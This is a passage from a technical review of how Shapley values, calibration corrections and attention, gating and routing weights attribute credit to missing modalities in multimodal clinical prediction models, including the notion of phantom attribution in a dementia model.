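MCal pulls masked predictions towards complete-data predictions, but it can't recover information that is absent from $z$. If everything is masked, every patient has the same $z$ and gets the same corrected prediction. At best, the class probabilities in that prediction match how often the model predicts each class with complete data.

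However, MCal can hide a weakness of the original model. Suppose cognitive scores and PET always agree, and the model relies mainly on PET. Without PET, its predicted risk is 31% for people with poor cognitive scores and 29% for everyone else, so it never predicts dementia. MCal can widen this small gap until the predictions match those made with PET. PET's leave-one-out score then falls to about zero, which correctly reflects that PET is redundant but no longer shows that the original model misses every case of dementia without it.

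Another problem is that MCal is fitted to the class the model predicts from complete data, so a predicted risk of 60% is treated as certain dementia, and the model's mistakes are treated as correct answers. Even so, Sridhar and colleagues found that accuracy was similar or better with MCal at every fraction masked. This suggests that the masked outputs often contained distorted but usable information.

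Decker and colleagues instead fit a correction, called ReCalX, to real outcomes. It divides $z$ by a number that depends on the fraction of the input that is masked, which makes the model more or less confident without changing which class is most likely. ReCalX reduced the largest calibration error in all their main tests, by 7% to 92% for tabular data and by more than 80% for images. But with two classes, it can't move a prediction across 50%, so if masking pushes every prediction to 60% when the true rate is 30%, ReCalX can't fully correct the error.

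### Independent and conditional draws

Another drawback of a fixed substitute, described in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), is that an input equal to the substitute gets no credit. If a patient's MRI measurements equal the average, replacing them with the average doesn't change the model's output, even if a normal scan is good evidence against dementia. Kamalov reports scores against both an average input and a sample of participants, and the two give different results for the model that uses mean imputation.

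Researchers can avoid a single fixed value by filling in the masked inputs with many sets of real or simulated values and averaging the predictions. With independent draws, the values come from the whole population, whatever the patient's other inputs are. With conditional draws, they come from the distribution of values among patients who match this one on the remaining inputs. In symbols,

$$v_{\text{ind}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big], \qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \mid X_S = x_S\big]$$

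where $f$ is the model, $x_S$ is the patient's data for the inputs in $S$, and $X_{\bar S}$ is the data drawn for the others. Many papers use the terms "interventional" or "marginal" for independent draws, and "observational" for conditional ones.

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, give an example where the two methods disagree. A and B are always equal, with 0 and 1 equally likely. The model outputs A and ignores B. For a patient with A = B = 1, the values are:

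| | Independent draws | Conditional draws |
|---|---|---|
| Neither input | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| A alone | 1 | 1 |
| B alone | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both inputs | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of A | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Shapley value of B | 0 | 1/4 |

B gets no credit with independent draws, because knowing B doesn't affect the values drawn for A. If the draws are conditional, B gets half the credit, because when B = 1, the value drawn for A must also be 1.

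If A goes missing, B's score rises from 1/4 to 1/2 with conditional draws, so B seems to compensate for A. With independent draws, B's score stays at zero. The model ignores B in both cases, so the apparent compensation comes entirely from using B to fill in A.

### True to the model or true to the data

Janzing and colleagues argue for independent draws on causal grounds. A model's inputs cause its output, so to measure the effect of one input, a researcher should set that input without changing the others. With independent draws, an input that the model ignores always gets a score of zero.

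In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) object that independent draws create unrealistic combinations of data, on which a model may behave unpredictably. They generated data with 20 features that normally agreed, plus outliers in which the first five features disagreed with the rest. A detector identified every outlier, so the five highest scores should have gone to those five features. With independent draws, at least one went to another feature in a quarter of cases with very little noise and in two-thirds with the most noise. Such errors were far less common with conditional draws.

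Frye and colleagues also trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then fine-tuned it to depend less on the person's recorded sex. The two versions made the same prediction for 98.5% of people. With independent draws, the score for sex fell to zero in the fine-tuned version, while conditional draws gave similar scores for both. The zero is accurate in that changing the recorded sex alone would have little effect on the output, but it doesn't justify calling the network fair, since its predictions had hardly changed.

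Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the choice depends on the purpose. They recommend independent draws for explaining a loan refusal, because the applicant wants to know what the bank's model responds to. In their test on loan data, changing the features that ranked highest under independent draws reduced the predicted risk of default much faster. However, the test favours independent draws by design, because it set each feature to its average in a linear model, and the independent score measures exactly the resulting change.

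A biologist looking for genes that affect a drug response cares less about any particular model. Chen and colleagues simulated a response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and they found more of the 40 with conditional draws than with independent draws. But they got a similar improvement by keeping independent draws and switching to a model that spreads its weights over correlated genes. Training that model took seconds, while the calculations for conditional draws took six hours.

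*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) offers a third option, which accounts for how the inputs affect one another. For instance, a genotype would get credit for an effect that works through amyloid, but amyloid would get no credit for the genotype's effect. This method requires researchers to know the causal structure, at least roughly.

Conditional draws are also hard to do well. *A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) lists the need to model the relationships between inputs as a disadvantage, and *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) finds that the scores are highly sensitive to sparse data. Kamalov's study has only 307 complete records, so few people would closely match any given patient on several modalities. Ease of understanding doesn't show which method is better either. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts rated a version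 that draws every feature separately as the clearest, although it creates even more combinations that could not occur.

Conditional draws are better for testing whether two modalities carry the same information, provided the model is good. Frye and colleagues show that, for an ideal model, the conditional value of a subset of inputs is the true probability of the outcome given those inputs. In one of their experiments, conditional scores also agreed with scores from 1,024 separately trained models, one for each subset of ten features. Independent draws are better for finding which inputs an existing model responds to. In the example with A and B, the interaction is −1/2 with conditional draws, indicating redundancy, and zero with independent draws.

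Neither method shows how a model behaves in a clinic that always replaces a missing scan with zeros. To test that, researchers need to use zeros too. Any distortion the zeros cause would also affect the clinic's patients, but it still doesn't show how much information the scan contains.

### Remedies and their costs

Most remedies change what the scores describe, because they add something to the model or replace it.

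| Remedy | Main cost | What the scores describe |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic replacement | A method for sampling or generating missing data | The original model plus the replacement method |
| Training with masked inputs | Retraining, or fine-tuning a copy | The new model |
| ShapKO | Retraining, with repeated tests on every subset of modalities | The new model |
| Token removal | An architecture that can run with fewer tokens | The original model, if it needs no retraining |
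| MCal or ReCalX | Validation data and access to the model's output scores | The original model with corrected outputs |

Training with masked inputs has the clearest theoretical support. *Knockout* (2024) analyses training in which inputs are randomly replaced with fixed placeholders. Because the choice of inputs to mask doesn't depend on the patient's data or outcome, a sufficiently flexible model learns to predict the outcome from whichever inputs remain. The placeholder must be distinguishable from real data, for example by being outside the range of possible measurements, so zero might be a poor placeholder for a measurement whose average is zero.

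*ShapKO* adjusts how often it masks each modality. With three modalities, it starts at a rate of about 21% each, so that all three are present half the time. At regular intervals it updates its weights, the normalised Shapley values described earlier, and sets the masking rate of modality $m$ to

$$r_m = r\left(\frac{w_m}{1/d}\right)^{\delta}$$

within fixed limits. Here $r$ is the starting rate, $w_m$ is the modality's weight, $d$ is the number of modalities and $\delta$ controls how strongly the rates respond. Modalities with above-average weights are masked more often, which forces the model to learn from the others.

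The placeholder affects these Shapley values too. If one modality's placeholder is especially disruptive, that modality looks important, and ShapKO masks it more often. Training the model on the placeholder more often may reduce the disruption, but the masking rates don't reliably show which modality was most informative.

On prostate cancer detection from three types of MRI, training with ShapKO gave an AUROC of 0.887 with all inputs, compared with 0.831 for ordinary training and 0.840 for masking at a fixed rate. It also changed how much the model depended on each input. Removing diffusion-weighted images lowered AUROC by 0.084 after ordinary training and by 0.112 after ShapKO. This difference is uncertain because the results varied considerably between test folds, but a model trained to handle missing inputs can still perform much worse when one is removed, and its attribution scores can't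 be used in place of the ordinary model's.

Researchers disagree on whether models need retraining to handle removed tokens. When Jain and colleagues retrained their models with half of the patches removed, the ResNet improved greatly but the ViT changed little, so they consider retraining unnecessary for ViTs. *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers* (2022) instead recommends either training with random masking or fine-tuning a copy of the model, called a surrogate, to handle missing patches. With a surrogate, researchers can study a model trained without masking, but the scores then come from the copy.

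The results for MCal also suggest that token removal is not always enough. Masking the attention to missing patches reduced the measured bias on chest X-rays only from 0.170 to 0.150. For the breast cancer table, Sridhar and colleagues used XGBoost, a decision-tree method with built-in handling of missing values, which more than doubled the bias, from 0.102 to 0.213. XGBoost learns from its training data which branch to follow when a value is missing, so complete training data may have given it no examples to learn from.

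## Why does a modality that was never measured receive credit?

When a modality is missing, a model still responds to whatever input replaces it, and a contribution score may count that response as the missing modality's contribution. A patient who never had a PET scan can get a chart showing PET raised their risk. Kamalov calls this phantom attribution. It is often misleading but not always an error, because the absence of a test can itself be evidence about a patient.

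### Phantom attribution in a dementia model

Kamalov measured phantom attribution in the masking experiment described earlier, which hid every combination of MRI, PET, spinal fluid and genotype in the 307 participants with complete data. The five versions of the model differ only in how they handle missing modalities.

Each modality $k$ gets an exact Shapley value $\phi_k$ for each prediction. Phantom attribution mass is the share of the total absolute credit that goes to missing modalities:

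$$\text{phantom share} = \frac{\sum_{k \in M} |\phi_k|}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} |\phi_k|}$$

where $M$ is the set of missing modalities. If cognitive scores raise a patient's risk by 15 points, a missing PET scan lowers it by 5 and nothing else matters, the phantom share is 5/20, or 25%.

Shapley values also depend on a reference, and Kamalov used two. The mean reference is the model's prediction when every modality takes its average value. The background reference is the model's average prediction for a sample of training participants. The table gives results averaged over the fifteen combinations.

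| What the model receives | AUROC, complete data | AUROC, masked data | Phantom share, mean reference | Phantom share, background reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.909 | 0.881 | 0% | 17.8% |
| Multiple imputation | 0.907 | 0.892 | 20.7% | 22.6% |
| Learned token | 0.913 | 0.893 | 19.7% | 13.5% |
| Removed token | 0.915 | 0.895 | 19.0% | 13.1% |
| Missingness indicator | 0.916 | 0.897 | 11.8% | 11.7% |

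With the background reference, missing modalities received between 12% of the credit (with the missingness indicator) and 23% (with multiple imputation), even though the versions were almost equally accurate. The indicator's share was not significantly lower than those of the two token versions, which Kamalov had expected to give missing modalities little or no credit.

When only one modality was missing, PET received the most phantom credit (7% to 21%, depending on the version) and genotype the least (2% to 3%). This matches how much each modality changed the predictions when Kamalov restored it.

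The phantom share rose from 5–10% with one modality missing to 28–45% with four missing. Most of that rise comes from counting more missing modalities, since the share per missing modality rose only from 5–10% to 7–11%.

Phantom credit also affects how a removal plot looks. With all four costly modalities masked, demographics and cognitive scores together received 55% to 72% of the credit, and the masked modalities received the rest. If a researcher left the masked modalities off the chart and rescaled, the other two would total 100% and seem to have taken over completely.

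These results come from one author, one cohort and one architecture. The statistical tests compare fifteen cross-validation runs that reuse the same participants, so the p-values probably overstate the evidence for differences between versions. Because the phantom share is a percentage, it doesn't show how many points the missing modalities moved a prediction.

### Why mean imputation can score exactly zero

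With the mean reference, mean imputation has no phantom attribution. It replaces a missing PET scan with the average PET measurement, which is also the reference, so swapping one for the other changes nothing. This would be true of any model, even one that handled average values badly. With the background reference, the same trained model has a phantom share of 17.8%.

With the background reference, we compare the model's output for the average PET measurement with its average output for real PET measurements. In a linear model, the two are equal. *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) proves that in a linear regression with one input, a missing value filled with the average gets a Shapley value of zero.

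A nonlinear model can behave differently. Suppose a model outputs the square of a measurement $X$ that has mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The credit for a missing value filled with the mean is

$$f(\mu) - \mathbb{E}[f(X)] = \mu^2 - (\mu^2 + \sigma^2) = -\sigma^2$$

For example, a blood test result might signal danger when it is too high or too low, so that risk rises with the squared distance from normal. If half of patients are at −1 and half at +1, the average is 0. Filling in a missing test with this average makes the model assign no risk, although every patient actually has a risk score of 1. The missing test therefore gets a credit of −1, as if it had been measured and found normal.

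*Statistical Aspects of SHAP* (2022) reports a similar pattern. When the reference data are centred on the input being explained, only strongly nonlinear or strongly even functions (even functions give the same output for $x$ and $-x$) get non-zero scores. Kamalov's transformer is nonlinear, and its PET data include a yes-or-no flag for amyloid positivity, whose average is a fraction that no real patient has.

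Kamalov recommends the background reference as the default and argues that no one can interpret a phantom share without knowing the reference. The second point is clearly right, since mean imputation has the lowest phantom share with one reference and the second highest with the other. The background reference is better at exposing the effect of the substitute, but it isn't neutral either, because the scores depend on whose data are in the background sample. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* notes that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference point. Zeros don't solve the problem, since the meaning of zero can be arbitrary, as *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* points out.

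### Two accounts of the calculation

To calculate Shapley values for a patient without a PET scan, a researcher must also leave out other modalities, such as the MRI, and replace them with something. Kamalov's paper describes this replacement in two ways, which have different consequences.

According to the first account, the calculation replaces an omitted modality with the version's own substitute, such as the learned token. That token already stands in for a missing PET scan, so leaving PET out would change nothing, and PET's score would be exactly zero for every version with a fixed substitute. Multiple imputation could be an exception if the imputed values change with the modalities that remain.

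According to the second account, the calculation uses average values for the mean reference and other participants' data for the background reference. This account is probably correct, because it fits the table, including the zero for mean imputation, whereas the first can't explain the phantom shares of 12% to 20% in the token and indicator versions. If so, a missing PET scan gets credit whenever the model's output with the substitute differs from its average output with other people's scans.

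Researchers could therefore eliminate phantom attribution from any version with a fixed substitute by using that substitute as the reference, but this would not improve the model. If a learned token lowered every prediction by 10 points, those 10 points would become part of the starting value from which the scores are measured, and would no longer appear in the chart of contributions.

### Credit that belongs to another modality

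Even a perfectly trained model can have phantom attribution, because its best estimate of a missing scan's result depends on the patient's other data. Suppose half of patients have poor cognitive scores. PET scans are positive for 80% of patients with poor scores and 20% of those with normal scores, so half of all patients have positive scans. The risk of dementia is 10%, plus 20 percentage points for a poor cognitive score and 40 for a positive scan, which makes the average risk 40%.

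For a patient with a poor cognitive score and no PET scan, the correct risk is 10 + 20 + 0.8 × 40 = 62%. The table shows what three versions of the model would predict and how the background reference would divide the credit.

| Version | Predicted risk | Credit to cognitive score | Credit to missing PET | Phantom share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 50% | +10 | 0 | 0% |
| Imputation from the cognitive score | 62% | +10 | +12 | 55% |
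| Learned or removed token, ideally trained | 62% | +16 | +6 | 27% |

Mean imputation has no phantom attribution, but its prediction is 12 points too low. The other two versions predict correctly, but they credit part of the increase in risk to PET even though their only input for this patient is the cognitive score. A doctor who saw "PET: +12" would reasonably think that the patient had a PET scan with a worrying result.

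The imputed version gives PET more credit because the imputed value, an 80% chance of a positive scan, remains even when the calculation leaves out the cognitive score used to produce it. Adding the imputed value raises the risk by 12 points with or without the cognitive score. The token contains no such value, so adding it alone leaves the risk at 40%. It adds 12 points only when the cognitive score is present, so its average contribution is 6 points. This may be why multiple imputation had the highest phantom share in Kamalov's experiment.

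Conditional draws would fix the token version. If the calculation fills in PET data only from people with the same cognitive score, the cognitive score alone raises the risk to 62%, so it gets all 22 points and the missing scan gets none. But as explained earlier, conditional draws can also credit an input that the model ignores.

Imputation can also distort scores averaged over many patients. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Value Estimation for Multi-Site Data with Blockwise-Missing Features*, simulated one hospital with complete records and three larger ones that each lacked two of ten features. When they filled the gaps before calculating Shapley values for a linear model, the squared bias was 0.11, compared with 0.03 when they pooled the same records with nothing missing. Filling gaps with the mean and predicting missing values from the other features gave almost identical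 results. Li and colleagues take this to suggest that switching between standard methods doesn't remove the bias. However, they generated the features independently within each hospital, so the prediction method could do little better than the mean. The methods gave clearly different scores in Kamalov's data, where the modalities are related.

More accurate predictions don't guarantee more accurate scores. In one of Vo and colleagues' tests, on California house prices with 20% of the values missing, a method called missForest led to the most accurate predictions, but another, DIMV, gave the Shapley values closest to those from complete data.

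### When absence is evidence

So far, a missing scan has deserved no credit because its absence contained no information. But doctors often order a test because something worries them, so the lack of a test can suggest that the patient is doing well.

Suppose that among patients with the same cognitive scores and MRI results, 35% develop dementia overall but only 20% of those without a PET scan do. A model predicts 12% for a patient without a scan, and its average prediction with other patients' PET data is 35%. Adding the missing scan last therefore lowers the predicted risk by 23 points, and phantom attribution includes all 23. Of these, 15 are justified because patients without a scan do have a lower risk. The 8 unjustified points may arise because the value substituted for the missing scan resembles a mildly reassuring scan.

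If the hospital's scanner then breaks and nobody can have a PET scan, a missing scan is no longer informative. Patients without one now have a 35% risk, but the model still predicts 12%, so none of the 23 points is justified. Similarly, *Comparing methods for handling missing data in electronic health records* (2025), a study of bloodstream infections, notes that patients with more missing records may be healthier because staff saw no need for the measurements, but that this pattern can disappear if nurses have to tick a box for every routine check.

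There is good evidence that the presence and timing of tests are informative. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) studied 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, whether a doctor had ordered the test was associated with three-year survival, whatever the result. The timing of orders predicted survival more accurately than the test results did for 118 of the 174 tests where the paper compared them.

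In a more recent example, *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* (Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues, 2026) trained a transformer on blood tests from 3,905 people with myeloma or ovarian cancer to predict 162 complications. The average AUROC was 0.734 for the full model and 0.649 for one that received only the number of measurements and the period they covered. Random guessing would score 0.5, so the testing pattern alone was moderately informative. The paper filled every gap and marked every test as present, so the full model couldn't tell which tests doctors had ordered on a given day, but it could still use the number and spacing of the days with measurements. Removing missingness indicators therefore doesn't necessarily remove the information in missingness.

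Whether a whole modality was measured can also be informative. *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness* (Liang, Pan and Xiong, 2025) studied 20,000 patients in MIMIC-IV. Of the patients with all four modalities, 20.7% were readmitted within 30 days, compared with 13.3% of the others. The rates of later admission to intensive care were 7.1% and 3.2%. Some of these differences may come from how the dataset was assembled rather than from doctors' decisions about what to measure. The chest X-rays come from a separate linked collection, and only 7% of the patients had one that the study could use.

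In ADNI, by contrast, dementia was more common among participants with missing data. A model that learned from the other setting that missing tests are a sign of lower risk would be wrong in ADNI.

Even when a missing test predicts the outcome, the reason it is missing matters. Shi, Hubbard and colleagues (2025) point out in *Implicit bias in ICU electronic health record data* that differences in how often staff measure patients from different demographic groups can reflect implicit bias. If doctors undertest one group, a model may learn to treat their missing tests as a sign of good or bad health. The label "no PET scan: −15" would at least show a clinician that the model is responding to a missing scan, whereas "PET: −15" could be read as a reassuring result.

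### Separating the fact of absence from invented content

Kamalov acknowledges that the phantom share combines credit for invented data with credit for the fact that data are missing. The paper suggests that some of the credit in the token versions may be legitimate, because PET and spinal fluid data in ADNI are not missing at random.

That explanation doesn't fit the main experiment. Kamalov trained the models on participants with complete data, and the token versions learned about missing modalities only from random masking. A missing PET scan was therefore unrelated to a person's risk, so the models had no opportunity to learn that absence predicts risk. The test participants also had complete records, and Kamalov masked every combination of modalities for each of them, so absence was uninformative there too. The phantom credit in the token versions more likely comes from the patient's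 other modalities, as in the example above, or from imperfect training.

Kamalov describes random masking during training only for the two token versions. If the indicator version was trained only on complete records, its flag never changed, so the model couldn't have learned what the flag means. Its low phantom share would then be weak evidence of how indicators behave in a model that has learned to use them.

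A missing value can also receive credit when its absence carries no information. Vo and colleagues deleted values completely at random and trained XGBoost without filling the gaps. In their diabetes data with 80% of values missing, missing entries for body mass index and blood pressure consistently pushed predictions up. An individual missing value might deserve some credit because of the patient's other data, but when the deletions were random, it is hard to justify credit that consistently goes in one direction.

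One way to separate the two kinds of credit is to create informative missingness on purpose. A researcher could take participants with complete data and train one model after hiding PET scans at random. A second model would train on the same people after the researcher hid the scans of 70% of those who stayed free of dementia and 30% of those who developed it. In the second dataset, the information in absence is known. If 30% of all participants develop dementia, Bayes' rule gives a risk of about 16% for someone whose scan is hidden, before considering any other data:

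$$\frac{0.3 \times 0.3}{0.3 \times 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.7} \approx 0.16$$

The researcher could then compare the credit a missing scan receives in each model, using the same test patients. If the second model has learned correctly from absence, the difference should match the information the researcher put in. Any credit in the first model must come from the substitute or the patient's other modalities.

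Another option is to give absence its own term in the model. Liang, Pan and Xiong do something like this. After training, they calculate the average error for patients with each combination of available modalities. If that average is large enough, they add it to later predictions for patients with the same combination. This correction depends only on which data are available, so researchers could report it separately from the scores for the modalities' contents. It would still understate the effect of absence, because the rest of the model also receives the pattern of missing data and can use it before the correction is added.

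## Do attention maps and learned weights show what the model uses when inputs are missing?

Many models compute attention, gating or routing weights as part of making a prediction. These weights look like contribution scores, but each describes only one step of the calculation, and the prediction may depend on an input far more or far less than its weight suggests. They are appealing because researchers can get them from a single run on the patient's own data, without masking any inputs.

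### Attention weights and attention rollout

A transformer applies attention in every layer. To update token $i$, the model converts a relevance score $s_{ij}$ for each token $j$ into a weight $a_{ij}$, then adds up the contents $v_j$ in proportion:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}, \qquad \text{update}_i = \sum_j a_{ij}\, v_j$$

This conversion, called softmax, makes the weights for each update sum to one. A layer usually has several heads, which compute weights in parallel from different scores. Many models make their prediction from a summary token, and an attention map often shows the weights from this token to the inputs.

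A large attention weight has little effect if the content $v_j$ is close to zero or if later layers don't use it. Attention weights in the last layer can also be misleading, because by then each token contains information from the others, so attention to the cognitive-score token may partly be attention to information from the MRI.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, introduced attention rollout to trace attention back to the inputs. It averages each layer's attention matrix $A_\ell$ over the heads, mixes it equally with the identity matrix $I$ (because each token also keeps its previous content), and multiplies the results across all $L$ layers:

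$$\hat{A}_\ell = \tfrac{1}{2}A_\ell + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad \text{rollout} = \hat{A}_L \cdots \hat{A}_2\,\hat{A}_1$$

For example, suppose a two-layer model has a summary token, a clinical token and a token for a tissue slide. In the first layer, the summary token attends equally to the other two, and the clinical token attends only to itself. In the second layer, the summary token attends only to the clinical token. The slide's final-layer weight is zero, but its rollout weight is 12.5%.

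Abnar and Zuidema tested rollout on a model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word with an "unknown" marker and measured the change in the prediction. At the final layer, these changes had a rank correlation of 0.29 with raw attention weights and 0.71 with rollout. But on a model that classifies sentiment, neither method agreed well with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to small changes in each input. The correlations were 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout.

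Rollout leaves out the contents $v_j$ and everything a layer does besides attention. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats it as a description of how attention spreads information, not of how the model's internal states change. Rollout scores also have no sign, so they can't show whether a slide raised or lowered the predicted risk.

### A missing tumour stage

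Mendes, Pereira and colleagues used rollout in *Design Choices for Multimodal Transformer Learning with Missing and Longitudinal Healthcare Data*, the study of cancer survival described earlier. Their lung cohort has 1,365 patients, of whom only 71 had a CT scan and 33 a PET scan, and their kidney cohort has 618 patients. Each clinical measurement and each scan has its own token.

The study compared two ways of handling missing entries. Attention masking stops the model from attending to the tokens for missing entries, which in effect removes them. Imputation here means giving the model a fixed placeholder value, not an estimate. The table gives balanced accuracy, first with only the gaps already in the data and then with all tumour-staging variables removed at test time.

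| Cohort and inputs | Attention masking | Imputation | Attention masking, no staging | Imputation, no staging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung, clinical data only | 61.6% | 66.0% | 60.7% | 57.2% |
| Lung, all modalities | 68.3% | 66.9% | 65.9% | 62.7% |
| Kidney, clinical data only | 81.3% | 79.1% | 60.2% | 58.3% |
| Kidney, all modalities | 81.2% | 75.2% | 67.0% | 67.8% |

Attention masking did better than imputation in six of the eight comparisons, though several differences are small compared with the variation between test folds. When increasing shares of the kidney patients' clinical features were removed at random, attention masking did better at every level. Imputation had a clear advantage only for the lung patients' clinical data, perhaps because the model could use the placeholders as evidence about the patient.

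Mendes and colleagues then compared the two models' attention for one lung patient whose tumour stage was missing. The imputation model gave the missing stage high attention, while the attention-masking model gave more weight to the tissue slides. Both predictions were correct. The researchers suggest that attention masking may represent missing data more reliably and let the model draw on complementary modalities.

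This comparison is weak evidence for that. The attention-masking model can't attend to a missing stage, so all its attention goes elsewhere. The two models also learned their weights separately, so the difference between them doesn't show how either one responds to losing the stage. Attention to a placeholder isn't necessarily a mistake either, since the absence of a test can be informative. The imputation model gave little attention to the same patient's missing CT and PET scans, which makes sense if it was using absence as evidence. About 95% of the lung patients had no CT scan and 98% had no PET scan, so a missing scan provides little information about any one patient.

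For one kidney patient, every head in the final layer gave the slides zero attention, although a head in the first layer had attended to them. Mendes and colleagues rightly warn that looking at the final layer alone would have suggested the slides played no part. But the slides' non-zero rollout weight doesn't show that they affected the prediction. As in the two-layer example, rollout gives an input some weight whenever attention provides a path from it to the summary token, whatever information passes along it.

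### Attention to demographics in intensive care

Wang and colleagues took their attention maps from the final layer and averaged them over its heads. They arranged each hospital stay as a sequence of events in time order and passed it to a language model, which updated its prediction after every event. In one of two versions, they first trained the encoders contrastively, which gives data from the same patient similar representations and data from different patients dissimilar ones.

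In the case described earlier, the researchers removed one patient's vital signs and laboratory values from the input to the version without contrastive training. Most of that model's attention shifted to demographics, and its prediction became correct. The contrastive version's prediction and attention pattern did not change. They conclude that contrastive training protects against a dangerous reliance on demographics.

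Without contrastive training, the model predicted about as well as guessing. Across six language models tested on this dataset, in which most stays had only one modality, the AUROC for predicting 25 medical conditions was between 0.47 and 0.54 without contrastive training and between 0.71 and 0.74 with it. The attention may therefore have been unstable because the model had learned very little.

The position of the demographics could also explain the shift. In these language models, each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so early tokens receive more attention. If four tokens each spread their attention equally over the tokens they can attend to, the first token receives 52% of the attention on average and the last receives 6%. If one of the later tokens is missing, the first token's average rises to 61%, even though each remaining token still spreads its attention equally.

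Language models also tend to form an attention sink, a token that attracts a large share of attention whatever it contains. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, traced the sink at the first position to the structure of this kind of attention and found that it can form without meaningful content. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (2025) reports that a sink forms there even when training doesn't always start with the same token, and suggests that it helps models avoid mixing information too much.

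Wang and colleagues call the demographics an "attention sink" but interpret the attention as reliance on demographic information. In their other dataset, eICU, demographics have the earliest time in each sequence, but Wang and colleagues don't specify their position in the dataset with this patient. If demographics came first, or moved there when the vital signs disappeared, the new attention might have little to do with the patient's age or ethnicity. One precaution is to exclude the sink, as *On the Risk of Misleading Reports* (2025) does in its study of clinical models that read images and text. It sets attention to the start-of-sequence token to zero before comparing the two modalities.

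The shift towards demographics also didn't occur in every example. In one eICU stay, removing the diagnoses reduced attention to demographics and increased attention to a laboratory result, but the prediction stayed the same. Wang and colleagues called this a hidden dependency too. They acknowledge that causal interventions on these patterns were beyond the scope of their work, so they haven't shown that demographics drove either prediction.

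### Gating weights in brain tumour scans

Li, Chen and Han (2025), in *SimMLM*, use weights that act directly on the output. Each modality has its own network, called an expert, which produces an output $o_m$. A separate gating network gives each modality a score $g_m$, and softmax turns the scores of the available modalities into weights:

$$w_m = \frac{e^{g_m}}{\sum_{k\ \text{available}} e^{g_k}}, \qquad \text{output} = \sum_m w_m\, o_m$$

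A missing modality gets a weight of exactly zero. The weights are easier to interpret than attention because only the final conversion to probabilities comes between the weighting and the output. But a modality's effect depends on its expert's output $o_m$ as well as its weight $w_m$. An expert with a weight of 0.8 and an output of 0.1 adds 0.08, while one with a weight of 0.2 and an output of 3 adds 0.6.

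The test task was outlining brain tumours from four types of MRI scan: FLAIR, T1, T2 and T1ce (a T1 scan taken after injecting a contrast agent). In one example, when T1ce was missing, the gating network shifted weight to the ordinary T1 scan, which the paper describes as "aligned with clinical practice".

The paper's performance results don't suggest that T1 is the best replacement for T1ce. The paper measures overlap with the true outline by Dice score, which runs from 0 to 100. For the part of the tumour that absorbs the contrast agent, the average score without T1ce was 55.8. Removing T1 as well lowered it by 1.2 points, compared with 2.2 for T2 and 2.4 for FLAIR. T1 also scored lowest of the three when used alone. T1 may have been more useful for the patient in the example, but a plausible shift in weight can't establish that.

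As with the percentages discussed earlier, some increase in T1's weight was automatic. If the gating scores don't change, removing modality $r$ raises every other weight by the same factor:

$$w_m' = \frac{w_m}{1-w_r}$$

For instance, if T1ce has a weight of 60% and T1 has 20%, removing T1ce raises T1 to 50% just by rescaling the remaining weights to total 100%. Researchers should therefore compare the new weights with these rescaled ones. Only a difference shows that the gating network responded to the missing scan, and even then the substitute could be responsible, because SimMLM's gating network receives zeros in place of a missing scan.

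On a dataset of food photos with text, Li and colleagues also compared the weights with each expert's confidence in the correct answer. The correlation was 0.29 for images and 0.41 for text. They consider the weak agreement desirable because it suggests that the gating network uses context. But they would presumably also have welcomed a strong correlation, so this comparison isn't much of a test.

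Replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the average Dice score by 0.5 to 1.8 points, depending on the tumour region, so the learned weights helped, but most of the performance didn't depend on them. Averaging the weights over patients makes them even harder to interpret. *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (2026) notes that such averages combine different decisions for different samples.

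### Routing weights as an audit

Hooman and colleagues compare changes in weights with changes in performance. When they mask a modality, they disable its routes and rescale the remaining ones. They call this an audit of the model's reasoning.

The results for acute cerebrovascular disease, which includes stroke, show why the performance figures are necessary. With all inputs available, the model put 40% of its weight on a single route that combines X-rays and clinical notes, which could be mistaken for evidence that the two are complementary. Removing the X-rays lowered the F1 score only from 0.61 to 0.60, while removing the notes lowered it to 0.12. A route that combines two modalities can get nearly all its useful information from one of them, and its weight doesn't show which one.

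Hooman and colleagues noticed this discrepancy and suggest that the model may have learned a shortcut from keywords in the notes. The finding is useful, but it came from the drop in performance and counts against their broader claim that routing weights correspond to what the model functionally relies on.

A model can also shift weight to the remaining modalities and still predict worse than it would with only some of them. For predicting death in intensive care, the AUROC was 0.80 with all three modalities, 0.70 without the notes, and 0.76 with only the vital signs and laboratory data. So once the notes were missing, the model did better if the X-rays were missing too. Hooman and colleagues never removed the vital signs and laboratory data while keeping both other modalities, because they considered this clinically unrealistic. Their results therefore don't show how much the full model depends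 on the vital signs and laboratory data, which often gained weight when other modalities were missing.

### Is attention an explanation?

The argument over whether attention explains predictions began with text classifiers. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) compared attention weights with gradients and with how much the output changed when they left out each word. According to *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020), a review of the debate, attention often didn't correlate with the gradients, and Jain and Wallace could often find completely different attention weights that gave the same prediction. In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) changed the weights in trained classifiers and reached the milder conclusion that attention "noisily predicts" an input's importance but isn't a fail-safe indicator.

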